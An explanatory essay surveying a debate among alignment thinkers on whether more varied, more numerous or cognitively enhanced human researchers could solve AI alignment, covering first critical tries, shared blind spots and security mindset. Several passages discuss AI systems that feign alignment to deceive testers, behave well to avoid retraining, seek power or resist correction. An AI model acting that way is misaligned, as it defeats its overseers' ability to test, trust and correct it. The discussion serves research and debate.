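# Would more varied or more intelligent researchers help solve AI alignment?

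## What is the disagreement about?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems, including ones more capable than people, that reliably do what their makers or users intend. Researchers work on it in universities, nonprofits and the companies that build the systems. Some of them think it is very hard, and some of that group believe that the present researchers will probably not solve it and that hiring more people like them won't help much. They disagree about whether the field needs people with rare habits of thought, a wider mix of people or, most ambitiously, humans made more intelligent than anyone now alive. Sceptics reply that very capable people have already tried, and that most of them rediscovered ideas with known flaws.

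Part of the difficulty comes from how developers make AI. Programmers write explicit instructions for ordinary software, but developers train a modern AI system by letting it produce outputs, scoring them, and adjusting the system's billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training selects for good scores, whatever inside the system produces them. A system can therefore score well because it has adopted its developers' aims, or because it has quite different aims and behaves well to avoid being retrained. Behavioural tests can't distinguish these cases as long as good behaviour also serves the different aims.

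### Why failure may teach too little

Engineers mostly learn from failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment researchers will at some point be unable to do this. The *first critical try* is the first time an AI is powerful enough that nobody could correct a failure of alignment afterwards. Before it, developers can run as many experiments as they like, but only on systems too weak to do irreparable harm, and they then have to bet that what they learned carries over to a system strong enough to do such harm. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary human science could solve alignment if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

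The lessons might not carry over. Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares the problem to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The test doesn't work, because the borrower can also work out when stealing is worth it. The essay also describes Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded. No test on the ground had reproduced those eleven months, even though the probe's engineers understood the physics of their machine far better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network.

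Some faults may not exist in weaker systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that pretends to be aligned to deceive the people testing it. If we assume, for lack of better information, that this fault appears after about half of the other faults of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), then the remaining half will first appear when the tests can no longer be trusted.

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, wrote the best-known reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano grants that there will be a first critical try and that the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for its biggest questions. But he rejects the idea that experiments beforehand can achieve little. He argues that researchers can build toy versions of alignment failures, including deception. Solving deception would let them study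 the problems it had hidden, and they would fail anyway if they couldn't solve it. Christiano thinks the main problem is institutional, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), gives the example of the moon landing, which he says worked because engineers had practised in conditions enough like the real ones. So "you only get one try" is a different claim from "you can't rehearse well enough", and most of the fear depends on the second. The long comment thread under *Irretrievability* ended up close to the same distinction. Hardly anyone there denied that researchers will learn something before the critical try, but commenters disagreed about whether it will be enough, and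 one fairly objected that the essay doesn't specify the amount.

If it isn't enough, a great deal depends on researchers' judgment, which many people in the field criticise. Alignment is *pre-paradigmatic*, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its basic concepts, methods or tests of success. That makes it easy to fall into *streetlighting*, working on the problems that are easiest to make progress on, whether or not they are the ones that matter. The name comes from the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park and looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The alignment researcher John Wentworth opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with this joke and later calls the hope that the field would settle into a paradigm "basically dead". Even Christiano, who is far less gloomy, thinks many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties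 because people gravitate to whatever is tractable. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that the field cannot recognise real progress when it happens and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

The argument about researchers grew out of an argument about whether experiments on AI systems can separate good alignment ideas from bad ones. If they can, an average researcher with a good laboratory will eventually find the good ones, but otherwise someone has to see the flaw in an idea in advance.

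### Four ways to change who works on it

"Better researchers" or "different researchers" can mean at least four things.

- More researchers: more attempts at the problem, of much the same kind as before.
- More intelligent researchers. Intelligence here means general problem-solving ability, which IQ and similar tests measure imperfectly. A field can recruit from the top of the existing range, or wait for *cognitive enhancement*, the raising of human intelligence by technology, which Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, calls human intelligence amplification, or HIA.
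- Researchers with unusual *cognitive profiles*. A cognitive profile is a person's pattern of abilities and habits of thought, beyond their overall level of intelligence. A much-discussed example is *security mindset*, the habit of looking for ways one's own design could fail, and of distrusting it until there are strong reasons not to. Two people with the same IQ can differ enormously in this.
- A more varied group, which is a fact about a team and not about anyone in it. A recruit who brings variety to one team brings none to another team full of similar people.

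Hiring more intelligent researchers does not necessarily make a group more varied. A laboratory that hires the most brilliant graduate of the programme that trained all its other staff raises its average intelligence but not its variety. Hiring for a rare trait does not guarantee variety either, and a laboratory that hires fifty people with a strong security mindset may well become more uniform. *AGI Ruin* warns against paying "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million apiece and expecting great alignment work, which is evidence against reading Yudkowsky as asking simply for more intelligence.

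*Cognitive diversity* means differences among group members in knowledge, methods, assumptions and ways of searching for solutions. *Demographic diversity* means differences in sex, ethnicity, nationality, age or class. In *Hidden figures*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2021) counts a difference in information or thinking style as cognitive only if it is relevant to the task, while demographic differences concern how people identify themselves and one another. If a liberal and a conservative work on a problem where politics is irrelevant, their political disagreement adds no cognitive diversity. The two kinds of diversity often occur together, since people from different social groups have often had different experiences, and many philosophers of science think demographic diversity helps research for that reason. But either can occur without the other. Six people from six countries who took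 the same degree and read the same twenty essays may approach alignment in the same way, while six men of the same age and nationality may approach it differently.

Peters also discusses the view of some psychologists that visible demographic differences improve a group's thinking even when they don't come with cognitive differences, because people who expect disagreement prepare more carefully and voice dissent more readily. If they are right, demographic diversity might make alignment researchers check one another's work better without giving any of them a new idea.

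### Two diagnoses

Suppose the pessimists are right that the field is stuck. There are two quite different accounts of why.

One view is that alignment is too hard for humans at their present level of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, take this view in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humans are nowhere near solving alignment, though they don't think it is unsolvable. They also think humans aren't intelligent enough for their belief that they have a solution to be good evidence that they do. They point out that nothing guarantees the problems humans face will be within their ability to solve. They compare the situation to that of the alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of being about to make gold from knowing how to make it. They suggest that people somewhat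 more intelligent than Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice when they are fooling themselves.

The rival account is that researchers have a *shared blind spot*, an error or omission common to all members of a group, which adding similar members cannot remove. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in the field discuss their work, argues that some of the field's weak arguments survived because nobody questioned the assumptions behind them. The author suspects that what people read early on is partly responsible. Someone who first met the subject through "foom", the idea that an AI might improve itself to vast power almost overnight, may keep thinking in those terms for years, even while disagreeing with the idea. The field's publication habits might make this worse. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s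 insularity* (2026), safety researchers who expect human-level AI very soon see little point in spending time on papers, and the community has built its own parallel system for sharing knowledge. One possible blind spot is social science. *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) suggests treating alignment as a social science problem, since social scientists already have tools for understanding and aligning motives.

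The two accounts imply different remedies. If the problem is out of reach for people at present levels of ability, a more varied group at those levels will still fail. If the trouble is a blind spot, a more intelligent group brought up on the same essays may get stuck in the same place sooner. The most obvious evidence is that nobody has succeeded, which we would expect under either account. The example of the alchemists doesn't settle it either. Isaac Newton was highly intelligent and spent decades on alchemy. Like alchemists of every level of ability, he lacked the idea of a chemical element that no furnace could change into another, and that looks at least as much like a shared blind spot as like a limit on human minds.

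Both accounts also assume that the problem is that hard, which many researchers doubt. Christiano thinks society has put so little effort into alignment that nobody knows how hard it is, and that MIRI's failure to solve a particular subproblem is weak evidence that no one could. Others have since become more optimistic. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because current methods seemed sufficient, and in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) he argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likes the chance to improve safeguards step by step but adds that the work is still on "easy mode", because the models "aren't really superhuman yet". If the optimists are right, ordinary researchers in ordinary numbers may be enough, and deciding who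 else to recruit becomes much less urgent.

### What a blind spot does to the odds

An invented example shows how much depends on the diagnosis. Twenty researchers work on a problem, and each has a 5% chance of solving it. If their chances are independent, the probability that all twenty fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 64%. With forty researchers, it rises to about 87%. In this case, hiring more researchers helps, and so does making each one a little better.

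Now suppose that in 80% of cases the answer needs an idea that none of the researchers would ever try, and that in the other 20% each researcher has a 25% chance of finding it. Each researcher's overall chance is still 5% (a quarter of 20%). But the group's chance is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75²⁰), or just under 20%, and it can't rise above 20% unless fewer cases need an idea that nobody would try.

| Group | Chance that someone succeeds, if independent | Chance with a shared blind spot |
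|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher | 5% | 5% |
| 5 researchers | 23% | 15% |
| 20 researchers | 64% | 19.9% |
| 40 researchers | 87% | 20.0% |
| 20 researchers, each twice as likely to succeed where success is possible | 88% | 20.0% |

A funder who looked only at individuals could not tell which column applied, because the columns differ in whether people tend to fail together. If their chances are independent, twenty failures are unsurprising and it is reasonable to fund twenty more attempts. If they share a blind spot, twenty failures make it more than 99.9% likely that the answer is somewhere none of the group will look, so funding twenty more people like them would be close to a waste of money.

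Suppose instead that the twenty-first researcher is different from the others, can search the right area in a quarter of the cases where they can't, and then has the usual 25% chance of finding the answer. That person adds 5 percentage points to the group's chance of success (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25), while a twenty-first researcher just like the others adds less than 0.02 of a point. But the example assumes that the newcomer differs in a useful way. Most differences between people have nothing to do with the missing idea, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

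The 80% figure is made up, and real blind spots are surely less uniform, with some researchers noticing slightly more than others in some areas. The same reasoning applies elsewhere in AI safety. Developers often hope to combine several imperfect alignment techniques so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far these techniques would fail together, and tentatively concludes that several of them share many failure modes, though with notable variation. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* makes the same point about teams of AI agents built on one model, where adding more agents does not remove a flaw they all share.

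The calculations also favour the group because they count a success as soon as one researcher has the right answer. If twenty researchers each propose a solution with an independent 5% chance of working, on average one will work and nineteen won't. Someone then has to identify the one that works before the first critical try. If Yudkowsky is right that the field cannot recognise progress, the 64% is too high as well.

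The example doesn't specify what greater intelligence would change. It might only raise the 25%, making people quicker at finding what they could already find, and the bottom row of the table shows how little that would help. Or it might widen the range of ideas they could find. If the blind spot shrank from 80% of cases to 60%, the group's chance would double to about 40% without adding anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect relying on this second possibility when they cite Einstein, who reached general relativity from faint hints in the evidence, well before anyone saw satellite clocks drift. The worry in *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* is a reason to doubt it, because a brilliant newcomer to the field will probably start with the same reading as everybody else.

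## Why might alignment need people smarter than anyone alive?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for smarter humans by ruling out the alternatives. Many researchers who find alignment too hard hope that an AI will solve it for them. *Why would making humans smarter help?* explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to fail. An AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Its developers couldn't train it specifically to be good at alignment, because they have no known right answers to score it against, and they couldn't tell whether its plan was safe. If people alive today can't solve alignment and nobody can trust an AI to do it, the remaining option is smarter humans.

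### Alchemists and Einstein

The first premise is that alignment is far too hard for people at present levels of ability. A review in Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle and perhaps can't.

The next premise is that researchers' confidence in a solution is poor evidence that it works, as it was for the alchemists. Turning lead into gold is physically possible, and physicists can now do it in tiny amounts by knocking particles out of the nuclei, but it was far beyond the alchemists' reach. A companion page, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, makes the same comparison to criticise AI companies' safety plans. Half a dozen plans from experts may all be hopeless, though it is natural to assume that at least one has a chance. If the alchemists of 1100 had offered half a dozen plans for making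 gold, all of them would have failed, and so would any number of rabies cures from doctors who believed in the four humours.

Yudkowsky and Soares think scientists make this kind of mistake because of human failings, not because nature forces them to. People grow attached to their theories and give them up only after experiments have repeatedly contradicted them, if at all. This usually does limited harm, as it did in alchemy, but on the first critical try at aligning AI it might kill everyone.

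They cite Einstein as evidence that people can sometimes do better. Because he developed general relativity ahead of the data, they argue that people "one or two steps" beyond him might be able to do the same reliably. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed".

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly need people who are much better at rejecting bad ideas, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose that one proposed solution in a hundred would work, and that researchers endorse 90% of the proposals that would work and 30% of those that wouldn't. A proposal they endorse then has about a 3% chance of working. If greater intelligence only doubled the share of good proposals, that chance would rise to about 6%. If it only cut false endorsements from 30% to 1%, the chance would rise to about 48%, and cutting them to 0.1% would raise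 it to about 90%. Somebody would still have to think of a proposal that works.

### Was Einstein's confidence justified?

Yudkowsky first made the argument about Einstein in his 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test general relativity by observing a solar eclipse. When a journalist asked Einstein what would happen if the observations disagreed with the theory, he replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct.

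Yudkowsky defends this with arithmetic. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one hypothesis from 100 million takes about 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. With only 20 bits, about a hundred candidates would remain. So by the time Einstein wrote down the right equations, his evidence must already have singled them out. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had just enough evidence to find the theory but not enough to trust it, for example if finding it took 29.3 bits and he happened to have collected exactly 29.5.

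The first commenter under the essay objects that most theorists wrongly believe they are right, so Einstein could just have been lucky. Another adds that for every physicist whose hunch led to the right branch of mathematics, probably dozens or hundreds chose a different one. Yudkowsky's arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because if enough people guess, one of them will find the right answer without having the evidence for it.

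The real history is also messier than the version the argument relies on. In *General relativity pathway*, the historian of science John Norton describes years of mathematical struggle and warns that the ideas that guided Einstein may not survive as principles of the finished theory. For instance, there is growing agreement that general relativity doesn't extend the principle of relativity to accelerated motion in any interesting way. Einstein also spent about two years defending an earlier version of the theory, published with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in 1913, whose equations were wrong. That looks like ordinary overconfidence in the person used as the argument's model. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that this is why they ask for people beyond Einstein's level, but then his example shows only that brilliant theorising exists, not that anyone has ever had the reliable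 judgment they hope for.

Physicists could check Einstein's work against observations, but some alignment research can't be tested by experiment or formal proof. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for such work, which people can only think and argue about. The standard examples are philosophy and futurism, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of judging this kind of work pretty weak. Relativity was an enormous conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions. Even if Einstein was entitled to be certain in 1919, everyone else needed the eclipse to distinguish him from a dozen equally confident theorists. The people deciding whether to go ahead with the first critical try would have no evidence quite like that beforehand.

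### Stopping AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares attach conditions to the proposal that summaries often omit. They say that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside AI development. Even if weaker AI systems helped medicine create such people early, those people probably couldn't design a safe superintelligence in the middle of an arms race. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. A large number of enhanced researchers would then need "a significant number of years or decades".

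They are less sure of enhancement than of the shutdown. They write that it is very uncertain whether such a plan would work in practice, and they offer it as the most promising of several things humanity might try after a shutdown. They are happy to work with people who want to ban enhancement. On their page for prospective collaborators, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they say they don't claim it would be "easy or guaranteed".

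Yudkowsky believes that ordinary science could solve alignment with a hundred years *and* unlimited retries. A shutdown lasting decades would give ordinary researchers more time but not unlimited retries, and enhanced researchers' greater intelligence is supposed to make up for that lack. Someone who thinks, as Christiano does, that experiments on weaker systems will teach researchers most of what they need to know has much less reason to want enhancement, with or without a shutdown.

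### Benson-Tilsen's wider case

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, asks the broader question of whether raising human intelligence would make AI more or less likely to destroy humanity. Benson-Tilsen admits to believing in the benefits partly because Yudkowsky does, but also gives several independent arguments, which rely on different premises.

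One argument is the reversal test, which Benson-Tilsen takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on enhancement. Benson-Tilsen says that making people *less* intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably help. Benson-Tilsen calls this "not actually a proof", and the first step is weaker than it looks. A critic can reply that less intelligent people would take longer to build dangerous AI and might never manage it. Even if both steps hold, they show only that some higher level is safer than the present one. A large jump for some people could still overshoot that level or cause trouble on the way.

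A more specific argument is that alignment is a one-shot problem. Causing a big effect is generally easier than causing a good one. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Benson-Tilsen argues that causing a big effect also allows more attempts. People trying to build powerful AI can fail, see that they failed, and try again. People trying to make it safe can't try again after the failure that matters, so they have to understand the problem in advance. If thinking is the only substitute for trial and error, extra intelligence should help the people working on safety more than the people building powerful AI. The argument assumes that the first critical try differs so much from earlier ones that rehearsal teaches little, and that intelligence can replace experiment, which is the Einstein premise again.

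Benson-Tilsen also argues that humanity is short of ideas. Nobody knows how to align a general AI, halt progress towards one, or persuade nearly everyone not to build one for a hundred years. Getting ideas takes brainpower, so more brainpower should produce more of them. A shortage of ideas is a plausible obstacle to alignment, but a less plausible one to halting AI, where money and political will may matter more than any missing insight. The argument also assumes that present researchers lack these ideas because the ideas are too difficult for them, not because they share a blind spot.

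Smarter people might also reduce the danger from AI without solving alignment. Benson-Tilsen expects a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases to have less reason to take risks with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument on their collaboration page, and also hope that smarter people would write better treaties. The argument about cures applies only to the extent that people build AI to get cures, rather than to get rich or beat a rival.

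### Which side would gain more?

Enhanced people could also work on making AI more powerful, known as capabilities research. In the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects every reason to think that enhancement would make things worse. Benson-Tilsen disbelieves many of them as stated, though some give "some real pause". The essay assumes that anyone who wants enhancement can have it, since restricting it to the virtuous seems both unworkable and wrong, and considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points.

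The most serious of these reasons is that extra brainpower may not help alignment research much. In capabilities research, people can run many experiments and see what works, and a new training method can be combined with many existing systems, so one idea quickly leads to others. In alignment, according to Benson-Tilsen, most of the important problems appear only in AI systems that don't exist yet, and progress often means discovering another reason why a whole class of solutions fails. Such discoveries are useful but give people little to build on.

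Alignment may also be hard to divide among many people. Benson-Tilsen compares it to the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of proof strategies can't settle it, and a newcomer who hasn't learned these results will probably waste years on a strategy already ruled out. If alignment is like this, each researcher has to absorb most of the known obstacles before contributing anything, and a crowd of clever people will duplicate one another's work. A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that revenue measures progress in capabilities fairly objectively, while fallible people have to judge whether alignment research is any good.

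Finally, alignment seems to depend more than capabilities research does on traits that IQ captures badly, such as patience, humility and security mindset. Benson-Tilsen alludes to Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose enhancement makes people ten times faster at technical problem-solving, which takes up 90% of the time in capabilities research but only half in alignment. Capabilities research would then go about 5.3 times as fast, and alignment research about 1.8 times. These figures are invented, but the gap doesn't depend much on them. Equal speed-ups might not help either, because anyone who wants to build an aligned AI also needs advances in capabilities. Both kinds of research would just reach the dangerous point sooner.

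This is in tension with the argument from a shortage of ideas. Part 2 distinguishes "Red" capabilities research, which scales up proven ideas in huge data centres, from "Blue" research, which searches for fundamentally new ones. Like alignment, Blue research is short of difficult ideas, so enhancement should speed up both. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because people can do it on ordinary computers, without the power use that lets a government detect a data centre.

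Yudkowsky and Soares's first condition offers an answer: if governments have stopped AI development, there is no race for the enhanced people to speed up. This answer is good against Red research but weaker against Blue research, because a ban would have to hold for decades against people more capable than those enforcing it.

Benson-Tilsen's own replies are mostly in part 1. One is that a society that steers so many of its smartest people into building dangerous AI has a deep problem, and fixing it will also take brainpower. That may be true, but a defender could use the same argument to turn any harm from enhancement into a reason for more enhancement, so it can't count for much. A better reply is that more intelligent developers would be more likely to see the danger. Most people recoil from a needle just used on someone with HIV, even though they can't see the virus, because they understand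 transmission well enough for the threat to feel real. Sufficiently intelligent AI researchers might feel the same way about their work. And if many people who were clearly smarter than the developers called the work lethal, the developers would find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance.

This assumes that intelligence makes people take the danger seriously. Wei Dai disputes that in the comments on part 2, pointing out that hardly any of the world's most intelligent people work on AI risk. The degree of enhancement also matters. Benson-Tilsen thinks capabilities research can use many somewhat cleverer people, while alignment gains mainly from a few extremely clever ones. Early, modest enhancement might therefore do harm before stronger enhancement did any good.

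### Would enhanced people be overconfident too?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater intelligence to cure overconfidence, but part 2 gives reasons why it might make people more overconfident. People who are always the cleverest in the room may become too impressed with their own abilities and stop listening to advice. Those who choose enhancement while it is new and controversial, or choose it for their children, may be less humble and less cautious than average to begin with. The rest of society might also trust them too much.

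Enhanced people might also make the same mistakes as one another. The first to gain a great deal from enhancement could easily form one close community, agree about most things and check each other's reasoning less. They would then share blind spots, and the near-unanimity that Benson-Tilsen hopes would impress AI developers could result from those blind spots. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether enhanced people agreed because they were right or because they had grown up together.

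Part 2 compares unbalanced enhancement to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous without an adult's self-control. The worry is that enhancement will target what people can measure, in practice IQ, and leave wisdom unchanged. Benson-Tilsen replies in part 1 that wisdom and judgment are themselves difficult mental tasks, so they should improve with brainpower too. This may be true up to a point. Psychologists have studied whether more intelligent people are less biased, but only within the existing human range of intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what happens beyond it. Their wish to enhance people slowly offers some protection, since researchers could check whether judgment improved along with test scores in a first group before anyone went further.

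### Why would enhanced humans succeed where AI fails?

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* centres on the alignment MVP ("minimum viable product"), a term from Leike. Here it means an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. An alignment MVP would also be faster than human researchers, and its owners could run many copies.

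Carlsmith considers "enhanced human labor" for the case where neither humans nor an alignment MVP can solve alignment, and supports careful and ethical work towards it. But he notes in a footnote that anyone who thinks even an alignment MVP would fail needs to explain why enhanced humans would do better. In another footnote, he says it is "far from clear" that any amount of enhanced human labour would be enough in such a case.

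This is hard to answer if the doubt is about AI researchers' ability. If thousands of tireless AI researchers, all safe and all at least as good as the best living humans, would fail to solve alignment, it is odd to be confident that a smaller and slower group of people a step or two beyond Einstein would succeed. Such people might judge their own ideas more reliably, but it isn't clear why an AI at or above the top human level couldn't learn to do that too.

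But Yudkowsky and Soares's main doubt is about trust. *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes their book's answer that an AI able to solve the problem would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They don't believe anyone will manage to build the safe AI that Carlsmith defines. On this view, enhanced humans needn't be cleverer than such an AI; they only need to be trustworthy. Carlsmith sees a similar appeal in enhanced humans, since they might have human-like values by default, while an alignment MVP probably requires some success in giving an AI such values.

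Even if the rest of humanity trusted enhanced researchers' motives, it couldn't check their work. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. Both are honest humans, and people still couldn't work out who was right. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against relying on AI systems for alignment research, since they might lie. But if two honest enhanced researchers disagreed, a government couldn't work out who was right either.

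Carlsmith doesn't count on this path, mainly because biological brains are slow and nobody can copy them, so most forms of enhancement would need a very long pause in AI development. The only fast form that Carlsmith knows of is whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to produce partial emulations along the way, and that these would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities.

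### Are humans "pre-aligned"?

The reply about trust depends on the claim that humans come "pre-aligned". Yudkowsky and Soares mean that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and that the cleverest humans share the basic prosocial motives of the rest of us. They propose making people smart enough to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, not turning anyone into one.

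The claim is reasonable as a description of how these people would start out. A person with a somewhat better memory and quicker reasoning is still a person, and humans have a lot of practice judging each other's character. It is less certain that their character would stay the same. A commenter under *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objects that the hard part of alignment is raising intelligence without changing preferences, and that this applies to humans too. The objection is stronger against large changes than small ones, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to go slowly.

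One standard argument for fearing AI is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek it whatever its goals are. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith thinks this argument applies about as well to human-like motives as to alien ones. Carlsmith attributes people's ability to live fairly comfortably together mainly to the limits that society places on what any one person can do, since history offers little evidence that people routinely turn down absolute power when they have a good chance of getting it. Humans also aren't especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or switch them off, which is a trait many AI developers want their systems to have.

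Enhanced researchers may be "pre-aligned" in the sense that they wouldn't want humanity dead, but they may still not be safe to leave unsupervised. Someone somewhat smarter than Einstein couldn't take over the world through intelligence alone, just as Einstein couldn't. The danger would come from their job, because whoever builds the first aligned superintelligence decides whose intentions it is aligned with.

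Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab, and that ordinary problems of incentives and loyalty matter far more in a group whose task is to create superintelligence. They expect these problems to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. With methods that act before birth, nobody could choose the children for their kindness, but an institution could still refuse to employ any it distrusted as adults. Under the open access that Benson-Tilsen assumes, the people it turned away would be just as intelligent as the ones it hired, and only the ban on AI development would stop them from building their own superintelligence.

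## Is the missing trait intelligence or an unusual way of thinking?

Enhancement would mostly raise whatever IQ tests measure. That would help a lot if good alignment researchers differ from everyone else mainly in intelligence, but several people who do this kind of work think the main difference is something else. Yudkowsky thinks it is an ability to notice fatal problems that nobody has pointed out. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), the former cryptographer Wei Dai attributes his edge to self-scepticism and not having an employer. Wentworth looks for people with a physicist's ability and knowledge of mathematics, while one commenter replied that being able to tolerate years of confusion matters more.

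### Noticing the problem unprompted

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he worked out the dangers from "the null string", meaning no input at all. He finds it hard to be hopeful about anyone who waited for someone else to supply a persuasive argument. He doesn't know what this ability is or how to train it in others, but he guesses that it has something to do with security mindset and being able to work in a chaotic field.

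Yudkowsky's test for a core alignment researcher is whether they could write the list of dangers from scratch, without being asked. Reading the list and agreeing with it isn't enough. He expects parts of the list to be wrong, and thinks that finding the mistakes takes the same ability as writing it. By 2022 he had spent twenty-one years on the problem and had tried hard to find a replacement. He was still the one writing the list, and he took this as a sign that nobody else could.

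Yudkowsky also gives three reasons why proven geniuses from other fields probably lack the ability. They succeeded in fields where they could quickly find out whether they were right, and might do worse without that feedback. They chose fields where people would recognise their genius, even if humanity needed them elsewhere. The ability is also rare, so any given person probably lacks it. But this last reason applies equally to people who aren't geniuses, and a genius who did have the ability would presumably do more with it. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, since he thinks very talented people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading are more promising than a random person.

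Security mindset is the best defined of the proposed traits. Yudkowsky's essays contrast it with ordinary paranoia, which means thinking of attacks and blocking them one by one. Suppose a website keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinarily paranoid engineer imagines a thief copying the file, and encrypts it. But the website needs the key to check passwords, so a thief who gets in may find the key too. An engineer with security mindset asks why the website has to store passwords at all. It could instead store the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute from a password and very hard to reverse. The website could then check passwords by comparing outputs at each login, without having to keep a key secret.

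In alignment, ordinary paranoia would mean testing an AI for deception and training away each case found, which only deals with the cases somebody thought to test for. A researcher with security mindset would distrust the design until there was a positive reason to believe that the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

The comparison with computer security is imperfect because thieves exist whatever the engineer does, whereas, as Christiano notes, AI systems that are trying to cause trouble exist only if humans have already failed at significant parts of alignment. Too much suspicion can also lead researchers to reject solutions that work. In the earlier invented example, cutting false endorsements to 0.1% made researchers' endorsements right about 90% of the time. If they reached that 0.1% by distrusting nearly everything, and so endorsed only 10% of the working proposals instead of 90%, their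 endorsements would be right only about half the time. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of something similar, becoming pessimistic about a technique because one version of it fails, when later researchers could choose different details.

### Does it have to be unprompted?

In a comment on Christiano's reply, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment objected that no other field has this requirement. Nobody tells climate scientists that they can't help with climate change unless they discovered it for themselves.

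One possible answer, from the essay *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, is that what's missing is an understanding of why alignment is hard. Chemists can do good work without a theory of why chemistry matters because their field is mature. They can find out what is known and run experiments on the rest. Alignment has no such routine, so researchers who can't explain why it is hard can't tell whether their own projects matter. This is a good reason to insist that researchers understand the problem, but they could gain that understanding by reading about it.

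Christiano rejects the test for a different reason. He thinks the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, and that other researchers had no particular reason to write it. His organisation had already published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to tell its users what it knows. He counts at least ten difficulties in the report of the same type and severity as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half of them overlap. One he mentions is that an AI trained on human judgments will eventually learn to reproduce human errors.

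Silence is also weak evidence that people have nothing to say. The graduate student had written a private list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* as soon as it came out, and much of it matched Christiano's. When Yudkowsky asked why the list had stayed private, the student mentioned the effort of turning notes into a post, fear of looking like a self-important newcomer, and an expectation, which proved correct, that somebody better known would post similar objections. Another commenter told Yudkowsky that people had stopped proposing plans because he was so harsh about them. If that is even partly true, Yudkowsky's test selects for boldness and free time as well as insight.

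The test is also getting harder to run. AI risk is now so widely discussed that almost nobody can discover it without a prompt, so the people who would have noticed it unaided can't be told apart from everyone else. The other half of Yudkowsky's standard, finding serious flaws in existing work that its authors missed, is still usable.

### Self-scepticism and independence

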